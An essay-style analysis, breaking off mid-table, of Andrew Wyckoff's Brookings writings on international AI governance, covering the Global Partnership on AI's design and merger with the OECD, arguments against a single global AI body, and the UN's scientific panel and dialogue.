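# Andrew Wyckoff's Brookings writing on global AI governance and international coordination

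## Who is Andrew Wyckoff, and what has he written about global AI governance?

Andrew Wyckoff is an economist by training and a former international official who writes about how governments should work together on artificial intelligence. From 2009 to 2023 he ran the science, technology and innovation directorate of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Since then he has published on AI with the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington. Global AI governance consists of the principles, standards, laws and institutions through which countries try to steer a technology that companies build and sell across borders. Wyckoff thinks networked governance, in which many linked bodies share this work and none is in overall charge, can do it better than one global agency could. He also thinks that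 people who propose new international bodies underrate the mundane matters of structure, money and mandate.

### From Congress to the OECD

In 1985 Wyckoff joined the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on technical questions. He left for the OECD in 1990 and returned in October 1994 to manage the office's programme on information and communication technologies. According to the curriculum vitae that Brookings publishes, he oversaw forty people and thirteen ongoing studies, on subjects such as wireless telephony, data encryption and electronic commerce. Soon after he returned, Congress moved to abolish the office. He took part in the attempt to save it, worked on scenarios for smaller budgets, and helped to close it in 1995. That experience gives him good reason to ask who will pay for any new public body, though it would be too simple to trace his views on institutions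 to that one year.

He returned to the OECD in November 1995 and headed its economic statistics division, then its digital policy division. In July 2009 he became director of a directorate with about 200 staff and 20 million euros a year. It served six committees and eleven technical working parties, and hosted two outside bodies, including the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which governments launched in 2020 to bring officials and experts together. Wyckoff led the OECD's delegation at G7 and G20 meetings on digital policy, as Brookings noted when it announced his arrival (*CTI welcomes two new fellows*, 2023).

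In *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), Wyckoff judged that GPAI had struggled under its original design and welcomed its merger with the OECD's AI work. His own directorate had hosted GPAI, and the merger enlarged the role of his former employer. Few outside analysts could have known the subject as well, but he was not a neutral party. He was also known to the governments involved. Japan, which first put AI before the G7 in 2016, gave him the Order of the Rising Sun in 2023 for promoting digital economy policy through the OECD.

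Wyckoff became a nonresident senior fellow at Brookings in September 2023 and also teaches at the European University Institute and Georgetown University.

### The G7, the OECD, the UN and soft law

Most of Wyckoff's writing on AI is about which existing international bodies should do what. These bodies differ a good deal in size and power. The G7 is a group of seven rich democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the European Union also takes part. It has no founding treaty or permanent staff. Its presidency rotates among the members each year, and its leaders' agreements have only political weight.

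The OECD has a treaty, a permanent secretariat and 38 member countries that pay regular dues. Its staff gather comparable statistics, review national policies and prepare standards for the members to adopt. The OECD can make decisions that bind its members, but on AI it has worked through recommendations.

Nearly every state belongs to the United Nations, which has 193 members. The Security Council can bind them on matters of peace and security, but the General Assembly, where much of the UN's work on AI has begun, can mostly only make recommendations. In *Should the UN govern global AI?* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2024), Wyckoff and his co-authors concede that the UN can convene a wider group of nations than the OECD, the G7 or any coalition of leading AI countries.

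Much of what these bodies have produced on AI is soft law, meaning agreed principles, codes and recommendations that guide conduct but are not legally binding. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, is a statute with penalties. A government that ignores an OECD recommendation will not be taken to court, but it may have to explain itself to other members, and it may find that legislators elsewhere, standards bodies or trading partners have put the same text into enforceable rules. Soft law is quicker to agree and easier to revise than a treaty, which matters for a technology that changes this fast. But a government or company can endorse the text and then do very little.

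### The OECD AI Principles

The best-known piece of soft law from Wyckoff's time as director is the OECD's recommendation on AI of May 2019. Its first part sets out five principles for everyone who develops or operates AI systems:

- AI should contribute to inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.
- It should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy.
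- People should be able to learn when they are dealing with an AI system and to understand and challenge its results.
- Systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their working life.
- The organisations and people behind a system should answer for its proper functioning.

The second part recommends that governments invest in AI research, foster the data and computing infrastructure that AI needs, create a policy environment that supports trustworthy AI, prepare workers for change, and cooperate internationally.

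The history of the OECD's AI principles largely explains why Wyckoff trusts networks. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) traces them to a Japanese proposal to G7 digital ministers in 2016. The G7 had no staff to develop the idea, so the work went to the OECD, which did. OECD members and other countries, 44 governments by the paper's count, then adopted the principles, and the G20, which includes China, India and Brazil, used them as a basis for its own declaration. No single body had charge of the whole process. The example supports his case, but it is a favourable one, since broad principles that place no burden on anyone are the easiest to spread this way.

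Wyckoff contributed to the Principles, which member governments adopted, as a manager and not as their author. Brookings' profile of him lists them among the products of Going Digital, a series of two-year projects across the OECD that he and his team launched and led. The profile also credits him with overseeing the creation of a working party on AI.

The OECD revised the Principles in 2024, after Wyckoff had left, and among other changes added an explicit reference to environmental sustainability. Tanner, Belle and colleagues (2026) point out in *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape*, which Wyckoff co-signed, that the recommendation still does not specify how to measure or limit AI's energy use. This is fairly typical of soft law, because governments can agree that a subject matters well before they agree on specific measures or limits.

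### The Forum for Cooperation on AI

All of Wyckoff's joint work at Brookings comes from the Forum for Cooperation on AI, which Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a research institute in Brussels, founded in 2019. The forum brings together senior officials from Australia, Canada, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States with experts from industry, civil society and universities. According to its Brookings page, Cameron Kerry and Elham Tabassi of Brookings and Andrea Renda of CEPS now lead the forum, and Wyckoff supports it. The forum published its first large report, with fifteen recommendations on regulation, standards and joint research, in October 2021, while Wyckoff was still at the OECD.

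The meetings follow the Chatham House rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it or whom the speaker represents. This lets officials think aloud without committing their governments. But the published summaries use phrases such as "several participants", so readers cannot tell whether a view came from a ministry, a company or a professor. The forum's membership also matters when reading the summaries. Five of the seven governments also take part in the G7, and China, India and Brazil are not among the seven, although the forum has devoted sessions to Africa and Latin America.

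Brookings lists 29 of the dialogues up to March 2026, and some became papers. In May 2024, the forum's leaders presented what they called a "recipe for global governance", which compared a network of existing bodies with a new coordinating institution. The network paper followed nine months later. A July 2025 session on national AI strategies preceded a long report on AI sovereignty, the effort by states to control the AI systems they depend on.

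### The Brookings writings

Brookings published at least eight pieces under Wyckoff's name between February 2024 and August 2026. The GPAI essay is the only one he wrote alone. Kerry, Joshua Meltzer (then at Brookings), Renda and Wyckoff wrote both the essay on the UN and the network paper. A larger group wrote the sovereignty report, *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

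The other four pieces report on closed dialogues. They are the one on energy, *AI growth acceleration versus distributional fairness* (Tanner, Kyosovska and colleagues, 2026), *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026), and *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

| Date | Authorship | Main claim or finding |
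|---|---|---|
| 26 February 2024 | Joint argument, Kerry and colleagues | The UN has an essential part as a convener, but a single governing body should not be the goal in the foreseeable future. |
| 20 September 2024 | Wyckoff alone | GPAI struggled with its structure, budget and mission, and any new body must add something to the existing network. |
| 10 February 2025 | Joint argument, Kerry and colleagues | Centralising AI governance is premature; a distributed "network of networks" adapts faster and survives failures better. |
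| 17 February 2026 | Joint argument, Tanner and colleagues | Almost no country can supply all its own AI, so states should manage their dependence through alliances and varied suppliers. |
| 10 April 2026 | Dialogue report, Tanner and colleagues | AI's demand for electricity is rising fast, while most international frameworks on the matter are voluntary and lack common measures. |
| 5 May 2026 | Dialogue report, Tanner and colleagues | Faster growth from AI is plausible but depends on adoption spreading well beyond the leading firms. |
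| 17 July 2026 | Dialogue report, Tanner and colleagues | Maps of how AI rules and standards connect can help policymakers cope with their growing number. |
| 11 August 2026 | Dialogue report, Tanner and colleagues | The UN's forum on AI is advancing, and China is trying to build an alternative set of institutions. |

The GPAI essay is the best evidence of Wyckoff's own views. In it he also argues that a network of overlapping institutions is stronger and more agile than a single body, and harder for any one interest to capture. He advises the UN to act as a convener rather than build something new. We can therefore attribute his two main claims to him without guessing who drafted what in the joint papers.

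The joint pieces are weaker evidence of his views, but they do show which arguments he was willing to sign. His place at the end of the byline in 2024 and 2025 means little, because the names are in alphabetical order. "We" in these pieces often means the forum rather than the four individuals. The UN essay describes what "we" have done since 2020, three years before Wyckoff arrived, and the network paper attributes the forum's 2021 report to "three of the present authors", not including Wyckoff. Where a joint piece repeats a point from the GPAI essay, as the network paper does on the usefulness of the G7, one can safely call it his view. Where it goes further, as in the network paper's long comparison with the internet's architecture, the evidence only supports attributing the point to "Wyckoff and his co-authors".

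A dialogue report usually combines a background briefing and a meeting summary under one byline. The authors circulate the briefing before the meeting, and it can be attributed to them like any joint paper. The briefing on governance maps, for instance, restates their 2025 argument for a distributed system. The meeting summary records the views of unnamed participants. At the July 2026 dialogue, one speaker compared the UN's most plausible role to that of an orchestra's conductor, coordinating institutions that already exist. This is close to what Wyckoff wrote in 2024, but the Chatham House rule prevents outsiders from learning whether the speaker was Wyckoff, someone who had read him, or an official who had reached the same idea independently.

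### Who pays

Brookings and CEPS both disclose that they take money from companies with a large stake in AI rules. In the sovereignty report, which has the fullest disclosure, Tanner and colleagues list Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the chip manufacturer TSMC as donors to Brookings, and Amazon Web Services, Google, Meta and Microsoft as donors to CEPS. The network paper a year earlier named Meta and Microsoft as donors to Brookings, and Facebook, Google and Microsoft as donors to CEPS. In August 2026 Brookings described its gifts from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft as general and unrestricted, meaning the donors did not tie them to a particular project. The disclosures give no amounts, and each comes with a statement that donations did not influence the findings.

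Nothing in the published record contradicts that statement. But the conclusions do suit the donors. Companies that sell AI services and chips worldwide gain if governments keep their rules compatible, include industry in the discussion and give up on building everything at home. Google has quoted the UN essay on its policy site, in *A Collaborative Approach to AI Governance*, under a notice that it endorses no specific proposal. Wyckoff's opinions seem more likely to come from his years at the OECD, which has long worked through voluntary standards and consultation with business, than from a donation to an institute he joined in 2023. When he discussed how to fund a new AI body, he also warned that money from "Big Tech or rich countries" comes with conditions.

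## What does he think the Global Partnership on AI teaches about founding a new institution?

Wyckoff thinks that GPAI was the right idea but that its founders gave it a poor structure, too little secure funding and an unclear role. In his September 2024 Brookings essay, he presents it as a warning to anyone founding a new international body for AI, particularly the UN. He argues that political ambition can launch such a body, but someone then has to staff it, fund it and find it work that other institutions are not already doing.

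### From climate model to merger

GPAI began as a plan for an AI counterpart to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments. In 2018, Canada and France announced that they wanted to create an International Panel on AI. Its mandate, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, was to write reports and assessments to "guide AI policy development".

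The essay dates Canada's G7 presidency to 2017 and France's to 2018, each a year too early. Canada presided in 2018, as the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019) confirms, and France in 2019, the year of the Biarritz summit. These errors don't affect the essay's argument.

By May 2019, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the European Union had expressed interest in the panel. The United States was the only G7 country to refuse. According to The Next Web's *US joins G7 AI alliance to counter China's influence* (2020), White House officials feared the panel would hurt American technology firms, even though it would have no power to regulate them. Wyckoff adds that Canada and France did see the panel as a check on the free-wheeling American approach.

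The US changed its mind in May 2020. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, explained in an interview that democracies needed shared principles to counter China's record of "twisting technology" (The Public's Radio, *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China*). Wyckoff says the Americans also wanted to shape the new body from inside, and that they backed the OECD as its host and the OECD AI Principles as its foundation. He attributes the change of name to their wish to avoid any association with the climate panel. However, the new name may be older than American membership. BetaKit's *Canadian, Quebec governments pledge $15 million to create AI centre in Montréal*, apparently written soon after the Biarritz summit, already uses it, so the change may have been a concession to bring the Americans in.

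Fourteen countries and the European Union launched GPAI in June 2020, and it had grown to 29 members by the time it merged with the OECD's AI work in July 2024. Wyckoff calls this growth GPAI's most demonstrable success. The merged partnership had 44 countries, according to OECD (2024). These were the OECD's 38 members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore.

### Structure, money and mission

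Wyckoff writes that Canada and France liked the legal convenience of the OECD but really wanted an independent institution led by the two of them. So GPAI was split in two. A secretariat at the OECD served the ministers and officials, while centres in Montreal and Paris supported the experts who produced the reports. GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) lists Montreal as the contact for the groups on responsible AI and data governance, and Paris for those on the future of work and on commercialisation. The secretariat had to keep out of the substance of the experts' work. This left the OECD and the other member countries with no clear way to contribute to it, and those countries came to see GPAI as a Canadian and French project.

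Formally, the members had plenty of control. Under GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), a council of all members approved the themes, projects and budget, and the centres provided only "operational and administrative assistance". If Wyckoff is right, influence still went to whoever had the staff. That seems plausible, since the centres planned the meetings, hired the contractors and handled project money. The members apparently saw the problem too. The 2022 rules let other countries support projects through their own national AI institutes, and by 2024 there was a third centre in Tokyo, which the essay does not mention.

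This structure also made GPAI hard to fund. Governments can pay an international organisation fairly easily, but Wyckoff says it is nearly impossible for them to give money to another government's centre, so countries that might have funded the working groups had no practical way to do so. The secretariat could take money, but the founders had attracted members by suggesting that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind. Without a reliable income, the secretariat kept losing staff, and GPAI lost its early momentum.

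GPAI's funding was modest. A full contribution to the secretariat was 54,000 euros a year, according to GPAI's merger proposal (2024), so 29 members paying in full would have provided about 1.6 million euros. BetaKit reported that the Canadian and Quebec governments promised the Montreal centre up to 15 million Canadian dollars, or about 3 million a year if spread over five years. Together that is roughly 4 million US dollars a year, not counting the French centre. GPAI may therefore not have been much poorer than the body Wyckoff would consider viable. But its money was split between national and shared accounts, and contributions to the shared part were voluntary.

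GPAI was also short of labour, which Wyckoff does not discuss. In 2021 it had places for 100 to 150 experts and expected each to work six to eight unpaid hours a month. That adds up to the work of perhaps four to eight full-time employees, spread over four subjects.

Wyckoff suspects that confusion over GPAI's mission did the most damage. The experts had joined to make policy recommendations, as the 2018 mandate implied they would. Governments, including the US and some large European countries, insisted that policy was for officials at bodies like the OECD and the European Commission. They wanted GPAI to supply practical tools for carrying it out, and the terms of reference ruled out "developing high-level AI norms or policy". The experts grew frustrated and produced little that anyone used. Meanwhile, the OECD produced a definition of AI, a scheme for classifying AI systems and a project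 to track AI incidents, and experts who wanted to have an effect went there.

### What would a new body cost?

Wyckoff says a new international body needs at least 5 to 7 million US dollars a year, guaranteed for five years, or 25 to 35 million in all. He does not show how he reached this figure, but the climate panel that inspired GPAI has an annual operating budget of about 9 million dollars, according to Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*. His range is about 55 to 80 per cent of what that established panel, with its worldwide membership, costs. That seems reasonable for a minimum if experts continue to work unpaid, as the climate scientists do. Inclusivity would raise the cost. The climate panel spends most of its voluntary funding on bringing representatives of developing countries and economies in transition to its meetings.

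The climate panel is also a useful test of his diagnoses because it shares several of GPAI's supposed defects. The World Meteorological Organization houses its secretariat, and the panel depends on volunteers and voluntary contributions, yet it has lasted since 1988. So neither a borrowed office nor voluntary funding is enough to make an institution fail. The panel has a job that governments and experts both understand, which GPAI never had, so I think Wyckoff is right to put mission above the other two.

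The climate panel's finances make his demand for guaranteed funding look even better. In 2025 the panel spent 6.9 million Swiss francs and received only 3.8 million, according to a fundraising paper from IPCC (2026). If contributions stay at that level and spending continues as planned, its fund will be empty by the end of 2028, before it can finish its current round of reports. Wyckoff does not say which governments would commit five years of funding to a new AI body when they will not do so for the climate panel.

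### His advice to the UN

The essay appeared in the month of the UN's Summit of the Future, when the UN was considering what institutions to create for AI, and it draws three lessons. Wyckoff thinks the UN should convene the many bodies already working on AI, most of them outside the UN system, rather than run everything through channels it controls. If the UN divided the work among its own agencies and gave everyone else no part in it, he thinks it would repeat the mistake of Montreal and Paris on a larger scale. GPAI's history supports him if his account of why its members lost interest is right.

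He also tells the UN to use or repurpose an existing body with a good record before building a new one. GPAI is awkward evidence for this because it did rely on an existing body, the OECD, which gave it an office, a legal home and a set of principles. But the founders kept the substantive work elsewhere, so the lesson is that a host needs to take part in that work. The UN did not take the advice. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a new scientific panel on AI, which the United Nations' *FAQ* describes as the first global scientific body on the subject. The panel is much closer to what Canada and France first proposed than GPAI ever was.

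The last lesson is that inclusivity should not be the only aim, because speed, agility and capacity matter too. GPAI started small and nearly doubled its membership in four years, so Wyckoff concludes that a body can become inclusive over time. I find this the weakest of the three lessons. Countries that join late enter an institution after others have settled its offices and rules, which is how he explains the members' lack of commitment to GPAI. Membership also grew while GPAI, by his own account, produced little of use. Joining required little of countries, so the growth is little evidence of how well the institution worked.

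### Was the design really to blame?

Wyckoff had a stake in this story because he used to head the directorate that hosted GPAI. According to his curriculum vitae at Brookings, the directorate also handled digital policy, so the AI work that drew experts away from GPAI was partly his own achievement. He writes that the OECD "filled the vacuum", but governments may also have reserved the interesting work for the OECD, which then made GPAI look weak by comparison. He may still be right, but the OECD's success is not independent proof that GPAI was badly designed.

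Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology in Berlin who was among GPAI's first experts and was nominated by Germany, has published a rather different account. *Going Nuclear?*, which she wrote with Backovsky, attributes the clause against norms and policy to the Trump administration. GPAI's steering committee then read the clause so broadly that experts could not study AI governance at all for at least three years. Most experts had no contact with the governments that had nominated them. They sat in the audience at the first two annual meetings, though Japan improved matters in Tokyo in 2022. They had to choose their own problems and propose projects, and the steering committee chose among the proposals without explaining why.

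Much of this agrees with Wyckoff, especially on the muddled mission. But he attributes the muddle to a failure to agree and communicate, whereas Backovsky and Bryson blame governments that deliberately kept the institution weak. They also draw nearly the opposite lesson from GPAI's failure. They want a central agency with political and technical powers, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and would accept a strengthened GPAI in that role. GPAI's failure does not settle which lesson is right, because GPAI never had such powers. But it is evidence against the idea that better administration would have been enough, because governments would still not have wanted policy advice from a better-run GPAI.

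The essay doesn't mention that the merger was partly due to a deadline. The OECD's agreement to host the secretariat was due to end in December 2023, and talks on a new one failed that year. Also in 2023, GPAI's ministers pledged to strengthen its "unique and independent identity", a phrase they recalled in the New Delhi declaration of GPAI (2024). Members then extended the hosting for six months and considered two options, a secretariat outside the OECD or a merger. They chose the merger in March 2024, and their executive council approved the details on 26 June, four days before the extension ran out. At least one founding member, Australia, said publicly that it had supported the plan, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Because the alternative was to find a new host for a body with little money, the choice is only modest evidence that members shared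 Wyckoff's diagnosis.

### GPAI since the merger

Wyckoff predicted that the merger would solve all three problems. It has probably helped most with funding. The OECD's core budget now pays for most of the secretariat, and each member from outside the OECD pays 20,000 euros a year. With eight such members by 2026, their fees total about 160,000 euros, so the partnership depends almost entirely on the OECD's regular dues. Those dues are far steadier than the old contributions, but it is unclear from the dues or the fees whether GPAI's own work gets close to 5 million dollars a year.

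The change in structure is less complete. All members now take part as equals, and the merger plan included opening secretariat jobs to nationals of every member country. But GPAI's budget is part of the OECD's overall budget, and India and Brazil are not OECD members. The centres in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo also remain, with national funding, and may run their own projects under a related brand.

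At a meeting in New Delhi in February 2026, chaired by Singapore and South Korea, ministers reviewed GPAI's work toward its mission. GPAI's summary (2026) lists a database of national AI policies, live data on computing capacity and investment, analysis of AI agents, a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI and the Hiroshima reporting framework. It also mentions a study of AI in agriculture and a policy toolkit for economies worldwide, which GPAI is developing with non-member countries and organisations. The work is useful and fairly clear, and it fits the governments' long-standing preference for practical help. Much of it also looks like what the OECD would have done anyway. Ministers praised GPAI for connecting research and policy, though they were judging their own institution.

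GPAI now has more than 500 experts and 46 member countries, including new members Malta and Saudi Arabia, as well as the European Union, according to *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*. Wyckoff expected the merged body to be diverse enough to avoid being called exclusive and small enough to act quickly. Yet 38 of the 46 countries belong to the OECD, and Senegal is the only African member. The new GPAI may also be slower than the old one, which could decide by a two-thirds majority, because it works by consensus and a single member can block a report or keep a new country out.

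## Should one global body govern AI, and what is the UN's part?

GPAI never had power over any company or government. In 2023, a year before its merger, several prominent people proposed a global body that would have such power. Wyckoff and his co-authors replied that it was too early for one, and that the UN should bring existing institutions together. They are probably right that governments will not create a strong central body soon. But that does not show that a network of existing institutions could do the same job, and their case for that is much weaker.

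### The case for a central body

In May 2023, three of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, called for a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Under their plan, as described in the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), any company or government whose systems passed a certain threshold would answer to an international authority. The authority could inspect developers, enforce safety standards and restrict deployment. It could also track the use of computing power, according to Reuters' *UN chief backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency* (2023). In June 2023, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, backed the idea.

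The IAEA is an attractive model for governing AI. It has 178 members, helps them use nuclear energy, and inspects civilian plants to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. The Carnegie Endowment judges its record impressive despite notable failures, particularly over North Korea. AI developers and their governments are in a race, and anyone who slows down alone loses ground. A trusted inspector could assure each of them that the others were slowing down too.

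Guterres also appointed an advisory body of 39 experts. Its interim report, the UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), is often cited in support of a single global body, but it proposes less than that. As Kerry and colleagues summarised it in February 2024, the report called for a global framework with seven layers of functions, starting with scientific consensus among experts and building up to shared norms, compliance and accountability. The functions also included scanning for new risks and international collaboration on data, computing capacity and talent, according to the United Nations' *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023). The experts left open whether one institution or a network should carry out these functions, so Wyckoff and his co-authors could agree with much of the report.

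A "global body for AI" can have very different purposes. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, sorts 49 proposals into seven: scientific consensus, political consensus, policy coordination, enforcement, emergency response, joint research, and benefit sharing. Only enforcement needs the powers that OpenAI's founders described. A global scientific panel, for example, can work without authority over anyone.

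### The reply from Wyckoff and his co-authors

In the February 2025 paper on networks, Kerry and colleagues first reply that developers do not know everything a general-purpose model can do, and that others can change it after release by training it further. It is therefore hard to tell where between developer and user a danger will arise. AI also combines the general-purpose use of electricity with the immediate threat to national security that nuclear energy created. Electricity created no such threat, and nuclear energy had a narrow range of uses.

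The Carnegie Endowment adds that nuclear weapons need scarce materials and large programmes that are hard to hide, whereas most AI is easy to distribute. The most advanced chips are a large exception. OpenAI's founders wanted to oversee only the top end of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), which developers train on great numbers of these chips. According to Tanner and colleagues, a UN scientific panel reported in July 2026 that the United States had roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15 per cent. Inspectors would therefore have fewer sites to visit than one might expect for a general-purpose technology, although they might miss smaller models that later caught up. The greater obstacle is that they would need the consent of the American and Chinese governments, which distrust each other.

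Kerry and colleagues also wrote in 2024 that setting up bodies like the IAEA took decades and involved treaties. The IAEA itself opened in 1957, only twelve years after the first atomic bombs, though the full system of inspections took longer. In 2025 they contrasted this with about six months of 2023, when the G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, the White House obtained promises from leading companies, and 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety. The comparison is too favorable to networks, because all of these measures were voluntary and governments can write declarations quickly at the UN too.

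Wyckoff and his co-authors also expect agreement to spread outwards from small groups. Countries with similar interests and large AI industries can agree on more, and they have legal authority over the companies concerned. Others can join later, in concentric circles. But their example is military AI, where the innermost circle would have to include the United States and China, which are not like-minded. The principle seems to be that talks should start with the countries that can block a wider agreement. For frontier AI, that would also mean starting with the United States and China, not the G7.

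Their last argument is that several centres are harder to disable than one. If a summit fails or a government loses interest, work continues elsewhere, and overlapping bodies can try different approaches. Political scientists call this a regime complex, meaning a set of partly overlapping international institutions that work on one subject with no hierarchy among them. The regime complex for climate change consists of treaties, scientific bodies, development banks, the G20 and coalitions of cities. Networked governance is roughly a regime complex whose members share information and build on each other's work.

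The Carnegie Endowment also thinks a regime complex suits AI, but it gives more attention to the drawbacks. Because nobody is in charge, some work is duplicated or never done, and governments are hard to hold to account. Governments can also choose whichever forum suits them or set up a rival one. In cyberspace, disagreement among the major powers has led to extreme fragmentation.

### Is the internet a good model?

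Wyckoff and his co-authors take the internet as their model. Data can travel by many routes, so one failed cable need not stop it, and no central body governs the network. A loose collection of organisations maintains the technical standards, with limited government involvement. One of them, ICANN, manages domain names and numbers. The US government once helped appoint its board but later gave up its role, and Kerry helped work out the new arrangements, first as an official and then as a lawyer.

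The authors concede that AI raises many more questions of public policy than the internet's technical standards do, and so needs to involve more policymakers. The incentives also differ. Network operators largely follow the common protocols without being forced to, because they cannot exchange traffic with anyone otherwise, but an AI developer that skips a safety test still has a working product and may get it to market sooner. ICANN is also an odd example of decentralisation, since it has sole charge of a job that needs a single answer. AI governance could follow that precedent by using a network for most purposes and one authority for a few.

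The paper also cites Metcalfe's law, under which a network's value grows with the square of the number of its connection points. A group of *n* bodies has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible links, so doubling the number of bodies more than quadruples the links, from 45 for ten bodies to 190 for twenty.

But each link also takes effort to maintain. In a fully connected network of twenty, every body has nineteen relationships instead of nine, and small secretariats and poor countries' ministries would run out of staff first. New links are also less useful when the same governments belong to both bodies and hear the same news twice. If the twenty bodies communicated through one additional hub, they would need only twenty links. This is a good argument for a convener, although a hub is also a single point of failure, which the authors want to avoid.

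They admit that the internet's history is partly a warning. Network effects magnified the spread of harmful information, and engineers had to add security and privacy to systems that lacked them. This weakens their case more than they acknowledge. Fixing problems later is acceptable if the early harms are bearable. The UN panel warned in 2026 that by the time evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. If that is right, governance by trial and error may work for ordinary risks but fail for the worst ones.

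### What states gave the UN, and what they refused

Wyckoff and his co-authors want the UN to convene countries, widen access to AI, and help countries build the skills, data and infrastructure they need to use it. Kerry and colleagues give the UN a "vital organizing function" in widening access and building capacity, because it reaches across regions, alliances and income levels. Most of the work and money would still come from development banks, aid programmes, philanthropies and companies.

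In September 2024 the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy that gave the UN a similar role. It promised a scientific panel and a series of global dialogues on AI governance. According to Kerry and colleagues, the advisory body and an earlier draft had also proposed funding for capacity-building that the UN Secretariat would control. Member states rejected this and called for partnerships and the use of existing mechanisms. They also sidestepped the advisory body's proposal for a new UN body to coordinate technical standards, and asked existing standards organisations to collaborate.

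Part of the disagreement was between China and the United States. China wanted a central and coordinating role for the UN, where governments decide. The United States preferred to work with companies and other partners. It announced a 100-million-dollar programme to expand access to AI, with 30 million in foreign aid and the rest in funding or credits from AI companies. The outcome shows that Wyckoff and his co-authors had a realistic idea of what states would accept. It is weak evidence that states chose well, since governments that just disliked paying or taking direction would have made the same choice.

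The panel has 40 members from all five UN regions. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist. The panel presented its first report in Geneva in July 2026, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Tanner and colleagues report its finding that the software tasks AI agents can handle are doubling in size roughly every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents lag behind. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. That should let the panel avoid the kind of quarrel over policy advice that damaged GPAI, but others will have to turn its findings into decisions.

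The Dialogue cannot yet do so. It brought together all 193 member states, along with companies, researchers and civil society. The consultations beforehand drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most of the others put safety first. A second session is planned for New York in May 2027, and the General Assembly has not yet provided for a third.

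Oweke writes in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* that summaries of the two sessions will feed into consultations among governments, and then into a review of the Compact. At that point, states could begin work on a legal instrument or end the UN's work on AI altogether. Oweke expected the review between October 2027 and August 2028, but Tanner and colleagues place it in May 2027, alongside the New York session.

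### Compulsion, choice of forum and exclusion

Nobody in a network can compel a frontier developer to run a test or delay a release. Wyckoff and his co-authors can reply that national governments have this power, and that much of the response to AI's risks belongs at the national level. The United States has used this power. Participants at the Forum for Cooperation on AI's July 2026 dialogue mentioned the government's hold on the release of Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic.

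But US policy is generally voluntary. Tanner and colleagues describe a June 2026 executive order that sets up a scheme for developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release and disclaims any compulsory licensing. The European Union has postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. Whether developers face binding requirements therefore depends on politics in a few capitals.

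A central body would depend on the same governments, because it would have only the powers they gave it. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that Annalena Baerbock, president of the General Assembly, speaking in Geneva, called agreement among 193 states "almost impossible". A senior official at the UN's telecommunications agency thought binding global frameworks were essentially unachievable in the current climate. So a network is not enough, but a central authority may still be premature. "Premature" implies that its time could come, perhaps after a serious accident or an agreement between Washington and Beijing on inspections. Wyckoff and his co-authors do not specify what would bring that about, but they should, because governments would have to start negotiating such a body years before they needed it.

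A network also lets governments choose the forum that suits them. Kerry and colleagues warn that companies can exploit differences between national rules, but they treat overlap among international bodies mostly as a source of natural experiments. Such experiments are useful only if someone compares the results, and a government that picks the least demanding forum isn't testing which approach works. Their best defence is that a single body would not remove the choice, since states can ignore it or leave. A network can at least keep working when a large member leaves. Tanner and colleagues note that in early 2026 President Trump ordered the US government to stop taking part in 66 international organisations, 31 of them UN entities.

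The objection that the small groups exclude most countries is harder to answer. Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes that many of them have found it painful to correct unfair international rules once they are in place. One of his examples is tax, where countries are pursuing a UN convention because they object to how the OECD's solution divides taxing rights. This example is awkward for Wyckoff and his co-authors because their preferred network runs through the OECD. They accept that networks need more members to be legitimate, and in 2025 they pointed to 49 governments outside the G7 that supported the Hiroshima code. Adding the G7 brings the total to 56, fewer than a third of the UN's members, and the 49 were supporting a text that others had written.

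The UN's supporters have the stronger argument when norms are meant to apply everywhere. But universal membership does not guarantee that everyone affected is heard. Stokel-Walker found no one from civil society or academia on the AI for Good Global Commission, a new UN-backed group of political leaders and company executives.

### Does cooperation survive rivalry?

Many governments now want to depend less on each other for AI. In their February 2026 report, Tanner and colleagues define AI sovereignty as a range of strategies to increase a country's ability to make its own decisions about critical AI infrastructure and its use. They do not mean complete self-sufficiency, which they think is out of reach for almost any country. The AI supply chain, or "stack", has many layers, and a few countries or companies dominate several of them.

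| Layer | Where the strength lies | Ways to reduce dependence |
|---|---|---|
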